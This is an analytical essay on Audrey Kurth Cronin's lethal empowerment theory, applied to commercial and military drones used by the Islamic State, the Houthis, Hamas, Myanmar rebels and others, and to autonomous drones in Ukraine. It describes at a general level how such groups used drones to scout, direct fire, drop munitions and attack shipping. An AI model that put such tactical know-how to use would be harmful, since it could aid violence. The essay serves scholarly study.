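# Audrey Kurth Cronin on commercial drones as weapons of terrorists, insurgents and militias

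## Cronin's theory of why armed groups adopt some technologies

Audrey Kurth Cronin is an American scholar of terrorism and strategy. Much of her work is about how armed groups (terrorists, insurgents, militias, cartels and other organised non-state groups that use violence) get their weapons. She took a doctorate in international relations at Oxford, advised the US Congress on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and held posts in the offices of the Secretary of Defense and the Secretary of the Navy. Her best-known book, *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), is about how terrorist campaigns decline. In *Power to the People* (Oxford University Press, November 2019), she argued that cheap technologies on open sale, including small drones, give private groups abilities that once required a national army. She was then at American University in Washington. In January 2023 she moved to Carnegie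 Mellon University as founding director of what is now its Institute for Strategy and Technology. The university announced the appointment in *Audrey Kurth Cronin Named Director of the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Security* (2023).

Cronin's theory deals first of all with things that anyone can buy, such as commercial drones. People use the word "drone" for several kinds of aircraft, and what is true of one kind is often false of the others. A commercial drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that firms sell to hobbyists or businesses. Most are quadcopters, which fly on four rotors, and most buyers want them for filming, surveying or fun. The MQ-9 Reaper is a large military drone that flies long distances, fires Hellfire missiles and needs a state to run it. The United States used one to kill the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. Writing about that strike in *The Age of Open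 Assassination*, Cronin (2020) contrasted long-range armed drones with the quadcopter, which she grouped with smartphones, facial recognition and small satellites as newly accessible. A third kind, the one-way attack drone, carries explosives and destroys itself on its target. It is usually a military design, closer to a slow, cheap missile than to a flying camera.

### Open and closed innovation

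Cronin distinguishes periods of closed innovation from periods of open innovation. In a closed period, states or scientific elites restrict access to new technology. Her usual examples are nuclear weapons and radar, which required specialist knowledge and long government funding, and which secrecy rules kept from outsiders. In an open period, the public can buy new technologies, alter them, combine them and use them in ways their inventors never had in mind. Analysts of the closed period spoke of "dual use", meaning civilian and military, and of weapons that "proliferate" from state to state. *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* identifies four kinds of user instead of two: professionals, "prosumers" (amateurs who buy near-professional equipment), hobbyists and ordinary consumers. Cronin writes that the technologies these people use "diffuse" through ordinary trade.

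Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, dates the start of the present open period to 1993, when the US government, optimistic after the Cold War, deliberately opened technologies it had paid for to commercial development. The government network ARPANET became the internet, taxpayers had funded the Global Positioning System, and every major component of the smartphone goes back to a federal programme. She argues that the second half of the nineteenth century is therefore a better precedent for strategists than the nuclear age. People could then buy wiring kits, chemicals and explosives at the hardware store or by post, and inventors working outside government programmes produced technologies that changed later wars. Alfred Nobel experimented with nitroglycerine in a shed behind the family home, Guglielmo Marconi built his radio in an attic, and the Wright brothers designed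 their aeroplane in a home workshop.

The parallel with dynamite is persuasive about who can obtain the technology, but less so about what happens after the sale. In *Roundtable XII-14*, a joint review of Cronin's book by Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), the political scientist Jennifer Spindel observed that Nobel collected no information on who used his dynamite. By contrast, drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI sent location data back to the company at every launch, an example Spindel took from the book. Cronin calls this arrangement "the new feudalism", in which the customer owns the device but a distant company keeps the software that makes it work. The present period is therefore open in the sense that many people can buy the technology, but manufacturers keep a degree of control over their products that Nobel never had.

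### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Cronin bases her historical argument on two long case studies, one of them about dynamite. Nobel patented it in 1867 as a safer explosive for construction and mining. Armies found it "too shattering and unstable" for the long-range artillery they wanted, so it was revolutionaries who worked out how to use it in small bombs. The Russian group Narodnaya Volya killed Tsar Alexander II with it in 1881, and Irish nationalists and the international anarchist movement also took it up. Nobel tried to control the product through patents and his own factories, but imitators brought out as many as 125 varieties, and governments were slow to restrict something that railways and mines wanted so badly. It was also cheap, at thirty-six cents a pound in Oregon. New undersea telegraph cables and mass-market newspapers spread news of each explosion around the world, which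 encouraged further attacks. By the time the wave of bombings ended in the 1930s, it had reached 52 countries, according to US Air Force captain Matthew Ormsbee's review of *Power to the People*, published by Air University Press.

Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, reports Cronin's finding that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, gives 200 miles, but for "most" dynamite attacks in Europe alone, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Cronin infers from this pattern that bombers used what local factories made and local shops sold.

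That may well be right, but distance alone is weak evidence for it. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, more than England and Wales together. Explosives factories served mines, railways and growing cities, and ministers, policemen and bankers also lived in cities. To show that supply drove the attacks, one would need to know what share of the population, or of the likely targets, were inside those circles anyway. Comparing attacks in the same district before and after a factory opened would be a better test.

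Cronin borrows the political scientist David Rapoport's scheme, which divides modern terrorism into four waves, the first of them anarchist. Randall Law, the historian who introduced the roundtable, objected that the scheme leaves out the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, that of the Ku Klux Klan and its allies after the American Civil War. He thought her framework did not need the four waves. But the omission still matters for the claim that dynamite gave rise to modern terrorism, because lynching needed no new technology.

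The Kalashnikov rifle, or AK-47, came out of the opposite kind of system. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed it for Soviet conscripts with little training. It was short, light and very hard to break, and its parts were interchangeable. The Soviet army adopted it in the late 1940s, and Stalin kept it secret, withholding it even from the North Koreans, whom Moscow was arming in the Korean War. The world first took notice in 1956, when newspapers printed a photograph of the rifle in the hands of a Hungarian insurgent. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, then used it as a kind of currency because the ruble was worthless abroad. Factories opened in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany, and Yugoslavia copied the design without permission. Tens of thousands of rifles passed from those factories into legal and illegal markets. Cronin estimates that the Kalashnikov family eventually spread five to ten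 times as widely as its nearest rival, the American M-16.

She connects this to how often rebels win. In figures she takes from the Correlates of War project, an academic dataset on armed conflict, rebels won 34.9 per cent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950. Cronin warns that the rifle is not the only reason, and her warning deserves more weight than the figures, because in the same decades the European empires fell apart and two superpowers armed each other's enemies. Nobody has separated the rifle's effect from the effects of those changes.

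The Kalashnikov also fits poorly with the theory's main distinction, between open and closed innovation. A state invented it in secret, as a weapon, in the middle of what Cronin calls a closed century, yet it became the standard arm of insurgents. Her reviewers disagree about how to classify it. Deborah Avant lists it with dynamite as an open innovation, while Boyd Brown and Stiles describe it as closed, at least at the start. The case suggests that adoption depends on when control over supply breaks down, regardless of who made the technology or why. If so, armed groups can gain as much from a state that supplies drones freely as from the commercial market.

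### The criteria, and how well a quadcopter meets them

Cronin uses these cases to build what she calls lethal empowerment theory, which is meant to help predict which new technologies are likely to become popular tools of political violence. The theory draws a good deal on the work of the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who argued that established firms lose out to "disruptive" products, which look inferior to existing customers but are cheap and simple enough to win new ones. Dynamite, which the artillerymen rejected, fits that pattern. In the 2022 paperback of *Power to the People*, Cronin instead classes the Reaper as a "sustaining" technology, Christensen's term for an improvement that serves a firm's existing customers.

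The criteria appear in the conclusion of *Power to the People*, and reviewers list them with small differences. Hammes gives ten. The physicist Ruth Howes, in her American Physical Society (APS) review, omits cheapness and adds two others, so the two lists together contain twelve criteria. The technology should be accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, useful for many purposes, available off the shelf and no longer cutting-edge. It should also belong to a cluster of technologies that do more together than apart, have some symbolic power, and lend itself to unexpected uses.

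A consumer quadcopter easily meets most of these criteria. It is accessible and off the shelf, sold at stores such as Walmart and Target, and a basic model costs a few hundred dollars. It fits in a backpack. Software holds it steady while the pilot steers, often from a phone, and the pilot need not understand how any of it works. It serves many purposes, such as filming a wedding, mapping a field or watching a checkpoint, and after a decade of mass sales the ordinary model is no longer cutting-edge. It fits the cluster criterion best. A quadcopter alone is close to a toy, but combined with satellite navigation, a good camera, a phone and a video platform, it can be used to scout and make propaganda. The Islamic State put hobby drones to an unexpected use when it began dropping small munitions from them.

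Drones only partly meet the concealment criterion. A drone is easy to hide in a bag but much harder to hide in flight, when people can see and hear it and the manufacturer may be receiving its position.

Effectiveness is harder to settle because it depends on the standard used. A quadcopter lifts very little, and Howes complained that Cronin "does not make a strong case that terrorists can actually launch such attacks". The Islamic State had already launched some, but the complaint still has force as a point about scale, since a small drone does far less damage than the bombs and rifles that armed groups already have. Cronin does not claim otherwise. She sets a general threshold for accessible technologies, which is that they be "good enough to kill and to have widespread political impact", and she accepts that private users will be less competent than an army. Counting political impact makes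 this threshold easier to reach than one based on casualties, but much harder to measure.

Commercial drones fit Cronin's criterion of symbolism least well. Dynamite and the Kalashnikov made vivid images, and the rifle appears on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah. Spindel asked what happens to this kind of symbolism when the technology is everywhere. A terrorist holding up a smartphone looks like billions of other people holding smartphones, and a drone from a supermarket has much the same problem. In her published reply, Cronin takes up several of Spindel's questions but not this one. One possible answer is that the footage a drone records now matters more as a symbol than the drone itself. Drones would then meet the criterion, but only because of their video, which a group can also shoot with a phone.

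### Can two successes support a forecast?

Cronin spent ten years collecting her own data on terrorism because she found that the available data were good only from about 1970, and she also needed to study the nineteenth century. Stiles reports that graduate assistants from George Mason University and American University helped her compile two databases named after the book, one on innovation in political violence and the other on innovation by terrorists. She put both on her website, where others can check and reuse them. Law singled this out as an example for a field in which researchers share their bibliographies more readily than their data.

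To judge by their titles, though, these are records of innovation that took place. They can show how and when dynamite spread, but they are much less suited to showing how often armed groups ignored a technology that had all the right features, which a forecast depends on. The two case studies help to establish how likely a technology was to meet the criteria, given that armed groups had adopted it. Someone worried about a new product needs to know how likely groups are to adopt it, given that it meets the criteria. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred products meet the criteria and armed groups adopt two of them. Both would fit the theory, but a forecaster who used it to predict that all hundred would be adopted would be wrong about ninety-eight. This matters in practice because most of the criteria also describe a good consumer product, as Avant noticed in making a different point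 about beneficial uses.

Avant wondered why the book discusses dynamite and the Kalashnikov "and not others", such as other small arms, though she called this a quibble. Cronin replied in the roundtable that the book does cover others, including Colt's revolver, the Remington and Winchester rifles and a range of machine guns, and that it analyses why the explosives ballistite, guncotton and gelignite failed to catch on as dynamite did. She said the book was "not designed to be a randomized examination of all lethal technologies" but to explain why two standout technologies had such an outsized effect when other, better ones did not. She argued that no other firearm had come near the Kalashnikov's influence on political violence.

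This is a fair defence of the book as history. Cronin is right to compare dynamite with its failed rivals, since the period and purpose are roughly the same. But she gives the three failed explosives about two pages and dynamite two chapters, and she knew the outcome in every case before she began to explain it. The Kalashnikov is worth studying because it mattered more than any other firearm, but that doesn't help anyone recognise the next weapon like it.

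Some of the criteria also depend on hindsight. The Kalashnikov became a revolutionary emblem because revolutionaries carried it; in 1949, hardly anyone outside the Soviet army had seen it. Unexpected uses are by definition hard to score in advance, and a technology's effectiveness in the hands of an armed group becomes clear only once a group has tried it. The list, as Hammes and Howes report it, also has no weights or minimum score, so it is unclear how many criteria a technology could fail before being ruled out. The Kalashnikov itself fails a few, since it has one purpose and armed groups used it as expected.

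Radio-controlled model aircraft are a useful test of Cronin's theory. They were legal, portable and fairly cheap, and hobbyists flew them for decades before quadcopters arrived, yet armed groups made little use of them. Brown reminded Cronin of Rezwan Ferdaus, a Massachusetts man whose 2011 plot to attack the Pentagon relied on one, and she accepted that armed quadcopters are therefore "not that new". The theory can explain the long delay, since model aeroplanes take practice to fly and for most of their history could not be combined with satellite navigation or phones. If that is the explanation, simplicity and clustering matter much more than several of the other criteria, but Cronin's list presents all twelve as equals.

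Ormsbee also criticised the analogy, but on different grounds. He wrote in the Air University Press review that it is "a significant leap" from dynamite and the AK-47, both lethal by nature, to 3D printing, social media and civilian drones. Dynamite exists to blow things apart and an assault rifle to kill, and he found it unbelievable that their inventors could not have foreseen violent uses. He is plainly right about the AK-47, which leaves dynamite as the only one of the two that began as a civilian product and was turned into a weapon. His objection does less to weaken Cronin's account of how technologies spread, which depends far more on price and access than on what an inventor had in mind.

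The objection is strongest on what each technology contributes. Dynamite supplied the destructive force, while a quadcopter supplies what Cronin calls reach, the ability to act at a distance. The group must find the explosive elsewhere. Insurgents in a war usually have munitions already, and scouting and filming require none. A lone attacker in a peaceful country is much worse placed, because getting explosives is the hard part there and a drone doesn't make it easier. If the comparison with dynamite holds for drones, it should hold best in war zones.

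## Drones in the hands of the Islamic State, the Houthis and other armed groups

Cronin makes her case about drones in the eighth chapter of *Power to the People*, which is about reach. In a passage that Stiles quotes, she defines reach as "the ability to attack, to defend, or influence through the use of violence". A rifle also gives its owner reach by that definition, so the chapter's title covers AK-47s as well as drones, robots, smartphones and 3D printing. A drone adds distance, letting a group with no air force look or strike behind an enemy's lines while the operator stays elsewhere.

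The chapter's headings, in the published table of contents, distinguish between groups supplied by a state and groups that build up their own lethal drone programmes. Cronin's examples of the first are Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and militia, and Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, both backed by Iran. The difference matters for her thesis about open innovation because a group that buys quadcopters can order more, while a group with a patron gets what the patron chooses to give and may be slow to risk it.

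Hezbollah flew Iranian-made surveillance drones over Israel as early as 2004, before any other insurgent group, according to *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a survey for Australia's Lowy Institute. Yet Hezbollah accounts for only 3 per cent of the incidents in a dataset described in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal. The War Room article's explanation is that weak groups hesitate to risk military drones against a strong state because the drones are expensive and scarce. Drone use by terrorist groups has instead grown with progress in "expendable toy quadcopters and model airplanes".

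### The Islamic State's bought drones

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, is Cronin's strongest example because it relied heavily on hobby drones that anyone could buy. Peter Layton, writing for the Lowy Institute, traces the group's interest in drones to 2013. It tested several hobby models, most of them Chinese, and formed a drone unit.

The Islamic State found new uses for drones in stages. In August 2014 it posted a YouTube video that a quadcopter had filmed over a Syrian air base near Raqqa. The flight had revealed ways into the base that ground forces later used to capture it. During the siege of Kobane, a Syrian town on the Turkish border, quadcopters located targets for artillery and mortars and showed gunners where their shells were landing so they could correct their aim. Other flights shot propaganda footage. In the battle for the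 Iraqi city of Mosul, drone pilots helped direct suicide car bombs, and from early November 2016 their drones also dropped small munitions on Iraqi troops and aid distribution centres.

Commercial drones had been flying since the late 1990s, but insurgents did not use them for surveillance until 2014 or for attacks until 2016, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. This delay is consistent with Cronin's view that armed groups prefer technology that is no longer cutting-edge. The same essay describes a special unit that kept detailed records of operations to improve them. Although anyone could buy the drones, a campaign on this scale required an organisation with staff, territory and records.

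Doctor and Walsh (2021), in *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use*, cite the analyst Nick Waters's count of 208 Islamic State drone attacks in Iraq and Syria in 2017, or about four a week. Most were against military vehicles and troops, and fewer than 5 per cent were against infrastructure such as communication towers. A more famous figure is that the group flew 70 drones in a single day, twelve of them over Iraqi troops at once. Hammes writes that they almost froze Iraqi military movement. The figure seems to come from one recollection by General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, quoted in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. It counts the drones flown on an exceptional day and doesn't show how many of them attacked. Waters counted attacks, not deaths, so it is unclear how many people the group's drones killed.

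Cronin ranks the Islamic State as the most innovative user of accessible digital technology up to 2019. That judgement covers far more than drones. In the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Boyd Brown reports that her book also deals with the group's use of social media to recruit more than 40,000 members. The group's claim to originality is weaker on drones alone. Cronin has conceded that Rezwan Ferdaus's 2011 plot came first, and Paterson and Khalil cite an earlier case, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, which explored using a remote-controlled helicopter. Neither scheme led to an attack, but Hammes describes separatists in Ukraine using small drones against four ammunition depots between 2015 and 2017, at about the same time as the Islamic State or a little before. The Islamic State was, however, the first to use cheap drones in large numbers as a routine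 part of ground fighting and propaganda.

The Islamic State's drones did not prevent the recapture of Mosul. Layton judged that each attack did limited damage, but that the constant harassment lowered morale and slowed the city's recapture. Doctor and Walsh likewise found that the attacks disrupted battles but had little strategic effect. General Thomas said that the Islamic State had tactical superiority in the air close to the ground "for a time", and that his side could respond only with small-arms fire. An article in War on the Rocks calls the US Army's later efforts against these drones "largely successful". Figures compiled by the researcher Håvard Haugstvedt show that drone attacks by armed groups worldwide fell from 252 in 2017 to 35 in 2018. But the Islamic State was losing its cities in the same months, and all its 2017 drone attacks took place in territory that it held or was defending,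 so infantry may have contributed as much to the fall as any defence against drones.

### The Houthis and their Iranian designs

The Houthis, who hold Yemen's capital and much of its north, have fought a Saudi-led coalition since 2015, including Emirati ground troops until 2020. Doctor and Walsh count 115 Houthi drone attacks from April 2018 to October 2019, of which 62 were against civilian airports or critical infrastructure, 27 were against military bases or troops, and 26 were intercepted or hit unknown targets. The Houthis used ballistic missiles more often against military targets, with 45 attacks on these and 20 on civilian ones. Doctor and Walsh infer that the group sent drones against soft targets and saved its missiles for places with air defences.

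*Six Houthi drone warfare strategies* (2024), by the conflict monitor ACLED, covers more than 1,000 events between September 2016 and June 2024, with over 700 reported deaths. One-way attack drones account for 470 of the events and reusable drones for 155. ACLED had too little information to classify the other 479. Where the type is known, about three-quarters of the events involved one-way attack drones, which have little connection to the consumer market. ACLED thinks that the first model, the Qasif-1, was probably a renamed Iranian import, and that the Houthis began large-scale production around 2018 with technology from Iran. The drone that killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024, after a flight of some 16 hours and 2,600 kilometres, was also a one-way attack drone and was not available to consumers.

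The reusable drones are closer to what Cronin describes. In March 2021 the Houthis unveiled the Rujum, adapted from a six-rotor Chinese civilian drone, and they have also armed DJI models. ACLED attributes a 50 per cent rise in Houthi drone attacks inside Yemen between 2020 and 2021 to these cheap aircraft. That may overstate their role, because there was also a big offensive against the city of Marib in 2021, and half of that year's attacks took place in Marib governorate. Better evidence comes from the period after the truce of April 2022, when the front lines froze and both sides turned to attacks from a distance. The Houthis used cheap drones at the front and kept most of their one-way attack drones for more distant targets.

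A group with generous state backing therefore also chose to buy on the commercial market. Hamas did the same. Paterson and Khalil report that it used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, some of them against surveillance equipment, which delayed the Israeli response. By May 2026 Hezbollah was flying cheap first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the aircraft's own camera, against Israeli troops, according to Long War Journal's *POV* (2026). Both of Cronin's examples of state supply have shifted towards commercial drones since she wrote, which counts in favour of her forecast.

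The Houthis nonetheless fit poorly with the explanation in War Room, since they have used hundreds of drones of military design with no sign of reluctance. Hezbollah had few such aircraft and could not easily replace them, whereas the Houthis could build more. The important factor therefore seems to be whether a group can replace its losses, which it can do by building drones from a steady supply of Iranian parts as well as by buying them commercially. Cronin's theory covers commercial purchases in much more detail than this kind of production.

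Writers often cite the attack on the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais on 14 September 2019 as proof of what armed groups can now do. It briefly stopped more than half of Saudi Arabia's oil output, nearly 5 per cent of the world's supply. The Houthis claimed it and the United States blamed Iran. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen concluded in January 2020 that the Houthis had not launched it. The weapons, which included cruise missiles as well as drones, came in from the north, and the panel doubted that they could have flown from Houthi territory. In June 2020 the UN Secretary-General reported that the cruise missiles were of Iranian origin. Neither finding establishes who fired the weapons, and ACLED still calls the attack a joint Houthi-Iranian operation. In the roundtable, Brown used the attack, which he took from the *New York Times*, as an example of open innovation. It is a poor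 example because, if a state launched the attack with its own weapons, it belongs to the closed system that Cronin contrasts with the present.

The Houthis still benefited from the attack. Days after claiming it, they threatened the United Arab Emirates with similar attacks, and the Emirates finished withdrawing their troops from Yemen in February 2020. Doctor and Walsh think fear for Emirati airports and infrastructure probably contributed to the withdrawal, though victory was also becoming less likely.

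Houthi drones have achieved more against economic targets than in ground battles. They did not win battles on the ground, and the Marib offensive failed despite heavy use of them. ACLED argues that strikes on airports and oil facilities helped to push Saudi Arabia and the Emirates into the 2022 truce. The clearest case of what Cronin means by political impact came in October and November 2022, when a handful of drone attacks on tankers and oil installations did negligible damage but stopped the Yemeni government's oil exports, at an estimated cost of more than $1 billion in ten months.

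The Houthis' drones have been less effective at sea. Raydan and Nadimi (2024), in *Houthi Shipping Attacks*, count over 100 attacks on merchant ships and warships between November 2023 and December 2024, using several kinds of weapon. Up to June 2024, naval forces intercepted 75 per cent of the drone attacks on shipping but only about 16 per cent of the missile attacks, and drones were involved in only one in five hits. ACLED interprets the drone attacks as mainly a way to frighten shippers and make navies use expensive ammunition against cheap aircraft.

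CTC Sentinel found that neither American and British strikes nor the warships of several navies stopped that campaign. On 6 May 2025, President Trump announced a halt to American strikes (ACLED, *A Red Sea hall of mirrors*, 2025). Two months later the Houthis sank two merchant ships and killed nine seafarers, and they attacked again that September, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Houthis Remain Undeterred* (2025). Minor's *A Fresh Look at the Houthi Threat to Maritime Shipping* (July 2026) concluded that American and Israeli strikes had hurt the group without ending its ability to attack.

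Cronin has published little on the use of drones by the Islamic State, the Houthis or other armed groups. Her 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article on Hamas is about how the group might end, and in it she recommends that Israel support the growth of an alternative Palestinian leadership. The Jewish Independent's *A radical suggestion for destroying Hamas* (2024) summarises the article. An earlier essay in the same magazine, *Hamas's Asymmetric Advantage*, is about what it means to defeat a terrorist group. Neither is a study of drones, and she has written nothing comparable on the Houthis.

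### Drones and the killing of leaders

Sixteen days after the American strike on Soleimani, Cronin argued in *The Age of Open Assassination* that the United States had damaged a ban on assassination that worked in its favour. Assassination has long appealed to the weak because killing a commander takes fewer resources than fighting an army, so strong states had a selfish reason to forbid it. She traces the ban through the Lieber Code of the American Civil War and the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. States continued to assassinate people, but they did so secretly and denied it, which helped preserve the ban. Now the United States had openly killed a senior official of a country with which it was not at war, while cheap technology was making such killings easier for others. The United States, she wrote, "has lost its monopoly on precision targeting", and open assassination would help weaker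 states and armed groups more than it helped Washington.

The word "monopoly" overstates the earlier position, since the same article describes Israel's long record of targeted killing. In her recent examples, Russian agents used polonium in London and a nerve agent in Salisbury, and North Korea had a man killed with another nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport. These attacks are good evidence that the rule was weakening, but they have no bearing on whether quadcopters help armed groups to kill leaders, because states ordered all three and none involved a drone.

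There was better evidence in Yemen. In January 2019, a Houthi drone exploded over a military parade at al-Anad airbase, killing eight people, including the government's head of intelligence. That August, the Houthis attacked another parade, in Aden, with a drone and a ballistic missile. They killed at least 36 people, including the senior commander Abu al-Yamama, and fighting then broke out within the government's camp. The Houthis had targeted and killed important men far behind the front, with serious political consequences, much as Cronin feared. But they used military-type drones, and the deadlier attack also involved a missile.

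Assassination attempts with small or improvised drones have been less successful. Two drones carrying explosives failed to kill President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in 2018. The Iraqi prime minister Mustafa al-Kadhimi survived a drone attack on his home in 2021, and in 2025 the authorities foiled a jihadist plot to use a drone against Belgian politicians. These cases do not yet support the claim in Cronin's *Technology and Strategic Surprise* that cheap facial recognition tools "democratize assassination", though three cases are very few and most attempts to kill national leaders fail whatever the weapon. Paterson and Khalil, who describe all three, mention no facial recognition in any of them.

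Their survey does include two attackers who used a small drone for reconnaissance and then relied on a gun. The man who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had first scouted his targets with a drone, as did the attacker in one of the two attempts on Donald Trump's life in 2024.

### How far the practice has spread

According to CTC Sentinel, Haugstvedt's data contain 1,122 incidents involving armed drones and non-state groups from 2006 to 2023. All but 13 came after 2016, and 91.3 per cent were in the Middle East and North Africa. The annual total fell to 35 in 2018 but had risen to 265 by 2023, the highest in the series. *The Militant Drone Playbook* (Doctor and Walsh 2021) counts 440 attacks up to the end of 2020 and attributes over 80 per cent of them to the Islamic State and the Houthis.

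These totals are best read as rough minimums. ACLED records over 1,000 events for the Houthis alone, nearly as many as Haugstvedt records for all groups worldwide, so the two are clearly counting different things. The start of the record is also uncertain. Doctor and Walsh begin with a 2006 attack in which they say an armed Hezbollah drone hit an Israeli warship. They rely on a newspaper report from the day of the attack, but Hammes, like most later accounts, attributes the hit to a cruise missile.

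The data may be weakest on geography. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, repeat that more than 90 per cent of attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa. In the same article Richard Horsey, who follows Myanmar for the International Crisis Group, calls that country the most active drone theatre in the world after Ukraine. The Myanmar army's drones account for some of that activity, but the two statements are still hard to reconcile unless the datasets miss a great deal there. Researchers have studied the Middle East most closely. ICCT (2023), a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, chose five groups for its long comparative report, and all of them operate in that region.

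Myanmar is also among the best recent evidence for Cronin's argument. Resistance groups fighting the military government since the 2021 coup adapted cheap commercial drones and built some of their own, and Horsey considers these a key part of their unprecedented victories. The army then caught up, with Chinese and Russian help, and has reduced the groups' advantage without removing it. In Syria, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, had its own drone unit and factories, and Paterson and Khalil consider the programme important to its advance. Criminal groups in Latin America use drones for smuggling and to attack the state and one another. Groups also learn from each other, and ACLED believes that Houthi training and logistical help were behind the drone attacks that al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch began in 2023.

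Doctor and Walsh expected such growth, but they predicted in 2021 that the uses would stay the same. They use the political scientist Robert Pape's four types of air attack. Denial destroys an enemy's capacity to fight, and punishment hurts civilians until they press their government to give in. Interdiction cuts off supplies and command behind the front, and close air support helps troops in contact with the enemy. They found that armed groups use drones almost entirely for interdiction and close air support. Denial requires bases, supply lines and territory that a state could bomb. Punishment is feasible, but they suggest that drone attacks work poorly as terrorism because the attacker risks nothing and so shows no resolve.

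The later data only partly fit this. Haugstvedt's 2020 study classed 71.4 per cent of attacks as strikes on hard targets, meaning defended or military ones. In the data up to 2023, which include those older attacks, the share is 57.8 per cent, so it must be lower still among recent attacks. But soft targets include oil terminals as well as market squares, so the change may reflect Houthi economic warfare more than a turn to killing civilians. Syria and Myanmar are harder to reconcile with Doctor and Walsh's argument. Drones there were used in an ordinary role, supporting troops, yet they helped to bring down Syria's government and drove back Myanmar's army.

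Outside war zones, most recorded cases are arrests. Paterson and Khalil find that extremist plots involving drones have risen sharply over five years. In 2024, American authorities stopped one such plot against a Pride parade in Phoenix and another against a power station in Nashville. In November 2025, police in Queensland arrested seven people and found a drone fitted with an improvised bomb, along with 20 kilograms of explosive material.

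## Autonomous drones and swarms

Most of the drones that armed groups have used so far had a pilot or flew to a destination set before launch. In the ninth chapter of *Power to the People*, whose title begins "An Army of One Launches Many", Cronin looks at what happens as machines take over more of this work. Autonomy could let a group fly fifty drones at once without needing fifty pilots, since a pilot normally flies only one at a time.

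### The spectrum of autonomy

Cronin describes a spectrum with four levels, according to Stiles's review. An automatic weapon responds directly to a signal from its surroundings, and people only have to deploy or activate it. A one-way attack drone that follows satellite navigation to fixed coordinates works roughly this way, since a human chooses the target and launches it. A semi-autonomous weapon can sense and process enough to propose an action, but a human has to approve it. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs humans only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The journal calls the battery autonomous, but if that step is permission to fire, it is semi-autonomous in Cronin's terms.

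A supervised autonomous weapon acts on its own decisions while a human watches and can intervene. For example, a drone might find and approach a vehicle by itself while an operator follows the video and can call it off. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody approves the attack or stands ready to stop it. According to Stiles, Cronin thought fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist but were on the way. The drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 appears to have been fully autonomous.

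The steps differ in how much a human decides before launch. They are not a simple scale of human control, because at both ends the human may do nothing after launch. A person chooses the exact spot that a coordinate-guided drone will hit, whereas a fully autonomous drone selects a target within limits that people set. Many drones also combine steps. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes earlier models in Ukraine on which a pilot picks the target, and so still makes the decision to kill, while AI handles only the final stage of the attack.

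### Cronin's predictions

According to Spindel in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Cronin's main forecast is that armed groups are unlikely to obtain or adopt "full artificial intelligence" but will use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Her criteria would lead one to expect this. Consumer drones can already hover, follow a route or keep a moving cyclist in the frame, and these functions are cheap, simple and no longer new. A system that could plan an attack and adapt during it would be expensive, hard to use and cutting-edge.

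Stiles treats "full artificial intelligence" as another name for full autonomy, but a weapon that only has to recognise one kind of object can operate without a human and with very little intelligence. Armed groups might therefore get fully autonomous weapons without ever obtaining anything that deserves to be called full AI.

Cronin is more alarmed about swarms. The chapter's published table of contents lists sections headed "Autonomous Swarms" and "Small Autonomous Killer Robots". In the roundtable, Boyd Brown writes that Cronin foresees armed groups soon hacking or adapting swarms of drones with facial recognition software. According to Hammes, she observes that all the components of autonomous "slaughterbots" are already on sale. The word comes from a 2017 film by the Future of Life Institute, in which a fictional swarm of tiny drones uses facial recognition to find and kill people. The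 film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to the study *Drone Swarms*.

Although the parts are on sale, someone still has to make them work together in a very small aircraft, and recognising a moving face from the air is much harder than recognising one to unlock a phone. Cronin's finding that insurgents have historically avoided cutting-edge technology is further evidence against slaughterbots appearing soon.

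Other dangers in the book look more remote. Stiles mentions a warning about nanorobots that would swarm like mosquitoes and infect an enemy's bloodstream, and the ninth chapter has a section on self-driving truck bombs. Analysts have discussed self-driving car bombs for years, but no terrorist has yet used one, according to Broekaert and Clarke in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. Ormsbee complained that the book loses focus in its last three chapters because of digressions on microchips. Another fault is that the book presents dangers of very different likelihood side by side.

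### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

In 2023 Cronin remarked on Ukrainian software that guides armed drones despite jamming, which drowns out the radio link between pilot and aircraft. Pilots have also become prime targets. The Ukrainian and Russian armies therefore have strong reasons to automate the final approach or the entire flight.

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported that Ukraine had already taken the second course two years earlier. Its source was Kokhanovskyy, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator Mode", to attack anything they found in a given area. Kokhanovskyy said that nobody had a video feed or any other link to them,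 and his company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The account calls for some caution because it comes from one businessman, describing his own industry's products two years after the event. If it is accurate, armies reached the last step on Cronin's spectrum within five years of her book.

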